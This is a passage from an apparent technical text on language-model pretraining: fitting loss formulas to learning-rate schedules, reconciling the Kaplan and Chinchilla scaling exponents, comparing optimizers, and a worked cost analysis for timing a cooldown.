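The loss of 2.628 includes the noise at the peak learning rate, so the model could reach a lower loss. Lowering the rate from 0.0002 to zero eventually adds 0.2 to $S_2$ and reduces the loss by 0.082.

Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the loss of 60,000-step runs under schedules that were not in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2 percent. At a loss of 2.7, that error is about 0.005, which is roughly what this model would gain from 10 percent more training at step 60,000. The formula is accurate enough to estimate the gain from doubling the length of a run, but not the gain from a short extension.

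The formula fails when the learning rate gets close to zero. If an engineer cut the rate to zero in a single step, the model would stop changing, but the formula would still predict a further drop in loss of 0.08. Tissue and colleagues noticed the problem and tried a correction, but left it out because it hardly changed the fit.

Luo and colleagues' multi-power law avoids most of this problem. It has the form

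$$L(t)=L_0+A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right),$$

$$G(x)=1-(Cx+1)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $t$ counts steps after the warmup, $S_W$ is the learning rate summed over the warmup, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the learning rate lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the cut, and $G$ is the fraction of that reduction reached so far. $G$ depends on the learning rate summed since the cut, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, a cut to almost zero barely lowers the loss for a long time.

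The shape of $G$ comes from experiments in which the learning rate dropped once and then stayed constant. In one of them, the benefit rose quickly and then crept up to about 0.09. A power law fitted this slow approach better than the exponential that Tissue and colleagues' formula implies.

Luo and colleagues also derived a similar law for SGD on a quadratic loss, in which $L_0$ equals a quarter of the peak learning rate times the total variance of the gradient noise. This is the noise floor from the one-parameter model, summed over all directions. A long enough cooldown removes nearly all of it.

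The multi-power law was fitted to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and tested on six others of up to 72,000. The table compares its mean absolute error in predicting the loss with that of Tissue and colleagues' formula.

| Parameters | Tissue and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Even the smaller prediction errors are several times the seed noise. Luo and colleagues report that predictions deviate slightly in long runs and at high peak learning rates. The constants also change with the batch size, so they have to be refitted for a new setup.

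A harder test of a formula is to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, because the search tends to exploit any flaw in the formula. Searching with the multi-power law produced a schedule much like WSD, although the law was fitted without any such run, and the schedule's loss was more than 0.02 lower than cosine's. Luo and colleagues proved that the same search with Tissue and colleagues' formula produces a degenerate schedule, so that formula is safer for forecasting the loss of an ordinary schedule than for designing a new one.

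Several papers from 2026 extend these laws. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) builds on the theory in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*. It splits the excess loss into a learning part, which shrinks as the total summed rate $T$ grows, and a noise part,

$$\sum_i \eta_i^2\,K(T-t_{i+1}),$$

where $T-t_{i+1}$ is the learning rate summed after step $i$. The function $K$ falls as later training erases the noise from that step. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) applies the same framework to runs whose batch size changes.

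Other extensions replace the nominal learning rate with the effective one, which accounts for the length of the parameters. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to runs that used some methods of controlling that length, and the law also predicted runs that used another method. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget language model, adapts the multi-power law in a similar way for one group of weights.

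A loss forecast needs a separate term when the training data change partway through a run. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, studied language models that start training on images partway through. The loss on text rises when the images are introduced and then settles into a new decline, so their law adds a shift that grows and then levels off. Its typical error on runs not used to fit it was between 0.0015 and 0.0084, depending on the kind of data. Without such a term, a forecaster could mistake the shift for the end of learning.

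None of these fits guarantees that a power law will continue, so a forecast over the next doubling is much safer than one over the next five. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that an apparent power law may end when the model runs out of slow directions in which to improve, and that learning rate and batch size schedules can change or destroy the law in the measured loss.

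### Comparisons in the middle of a schedule

An unfinished schedule can also distort comparisons between models. One well-known disagreement was over how much to enlarge a model when more compute is available. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as the 0.88 power of compute, or the 0.73 power after a correction for batch size. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team put the exponent at 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 7.6, 5.4 or 3.2 times as large, respectively.

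The Chinchilla team suspected the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decay to each amount of training data, so shorter runs were still partway through the decay and their losses were too high. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result, then made one correction after another. The table shows the exponents for one of their two datasets; those for the other were similar.

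| Setup, with each correction added to those above | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size, with a constant rate instead of cosine | 0.497 |

Matching the decay changed the exponent by only 0.03. In the reproduction, the schedule was so long that the learning rate fell by less than 1.5 percent in any run that mattered. All the runs effectively had a constant learning rate, so noise raised their losses but didn't change the ranking of model sizes much. The warmup did more harm because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, and some small models reached their best amount of data before it ended.

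The unfinished schedule was therefore part of the problem, but mostly because of the schedule's beginning. Decay still lowered the loss, and did so more at larger scales. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also found causes other than decay. They attribute much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.5 to the 2020 study's small scale and its omission of the parameters that convert tokens to numbers.

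Mid-schedule comparisons are more likely to mislead when the candidates differ in how noisy they are or how much they gain from learning-rate decay. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. As the learning rate decayed, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once, so the leader at an intermediate checkpoint could finish behind another optimizer. Changing only the weight decay could also produce a fast early lead followed by a plateau. Wen, Hall and colleagues recommend judging optimizers only by their final checkpoints.

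Poor tuning had also distorted earlier comparisons of optimizers. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied setup made AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Papers on many new optimizers had claimed a speedup of about that size. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best of these optimizers was 1.4 times as fast on small models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores.

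Even when every run finishes its learning rate schedule, a ranking of data plans under one schedule may not hold under another. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes models that continued training on general text with a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate decayed throughout this stage, mixing in the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate was constant, saving it for the end was better.

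For a fair comparison, each candidate should finish a learning-rate schedule planned for the training length being compared, or copies of each should go through the same cooldown. Each candidate also needs its own tuning, at least of the learning rate, and the compute count should include every layer. The comparison should cover several model sizes and training lengths because the ranking can change. In Wen and colleagues' optimizer study, for example, Muon was best up to 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 8 times.

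One optimizer's advantage over another is easier to judge in data than in loss. Wen and colleagues fitted AdamW's loss as a power law in the amount of data, then solved for the amount AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers. The same method can convert a late gain in validation loss into an equivalent amount of extra data.

### Deciding whether to continue

Suppose that 1,000 steps of the 594-million-parameter run cost 20 dollars, and that the team would pay 200 dollars to lower the loss by 0.01. The second figure could come from the cheapest alternative, such as better data or a larger model. If the forecast gain from the next doubling is $g$ at step $t$, and the power law has exponent $a$, the first steps of that doubling each gain about

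$$\frac{a}{1-2^{-a}}\cdot\frac{g}{t}.$$

The first factor is 1.6 for an exponent of 0.3 and 1.7 for this model's 0.55, so the early part of a doubling can be worth the compute even if the whole doubling is not. The table applies Tissue and colleagues' fit to the constant phase. Its last row goes beyond the lengths on which they tested it.

| Step | Gain from the next doubling | Gain from the next 1,000 steps | Value of those 1,000 steps |
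|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.063 | 0.0053 | 106 dollars |
| 40,000 | 0.043 | 0.0018 | 37 dollars |
| 60,000 | 0.035 | 0.0010 | 20 dollars |
| 80,000 | 0.030 | 0.0006 | 13 dollars |

At step 40,000, the team should continue training at the constant rate. A 4,000-step cooldown would lower the loss by 0.066, compared with 0.007 for the same number of steps at the constant rate. But the gain from removing noise comes only once and will be about the same later, so it is not a reason to start the cooldown early.

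The cooldown's own steps count as well, because each contributes on average half as much to the summed learning rate as a step at the peak. A linear cooldown of $n$ steps removes about $0.082\,(1-1000/n)$ of noise, so one more cooldown step removes another $82/n^2$. At the assumed prices, a step has to lower the loss by 0.000001 to pay for itself. When the main phase has reached that point, an extra cooldown step gains half of it from learning and must gain the other half from removing noise:

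$$\frac{82}{n^2} = 0.0000005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 12{,}800.$$

The best plan is then to start the cooldown at about step 53,700 and end it at about step 66,500, with a predicted loss of 2.66. The cooldown takes up 19 percent of the run, within the 10 to 20 percent that Tissue and colleagues found is typically best.

Doubling the value the team places on each reduction in loss would make the best run only about 50% longer, because gains shrink so quickly. The forecast deserves more scrutiny than the prices. The team can check it by comparing the losses of cooled copies from steps 20,000 and 40,000. If the losses differ by close to the predicted 0.057, the team can keep its plan. If the difference is within the noise, the team should stop paying for more of the same training and look for what else is limiting progress, such as exhausted data or a model that is too small.

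Before the final cooldown, the team should save a checkpoint at the full learning rate. If the cooled model's loss matches the forecast, the team can stop training. If the loss is lower than predicted by clearly more than the formula's usual error of about 0.005, the team can refit the formula and, if the new forecast justifies further training, resume from the saved checkpoint.
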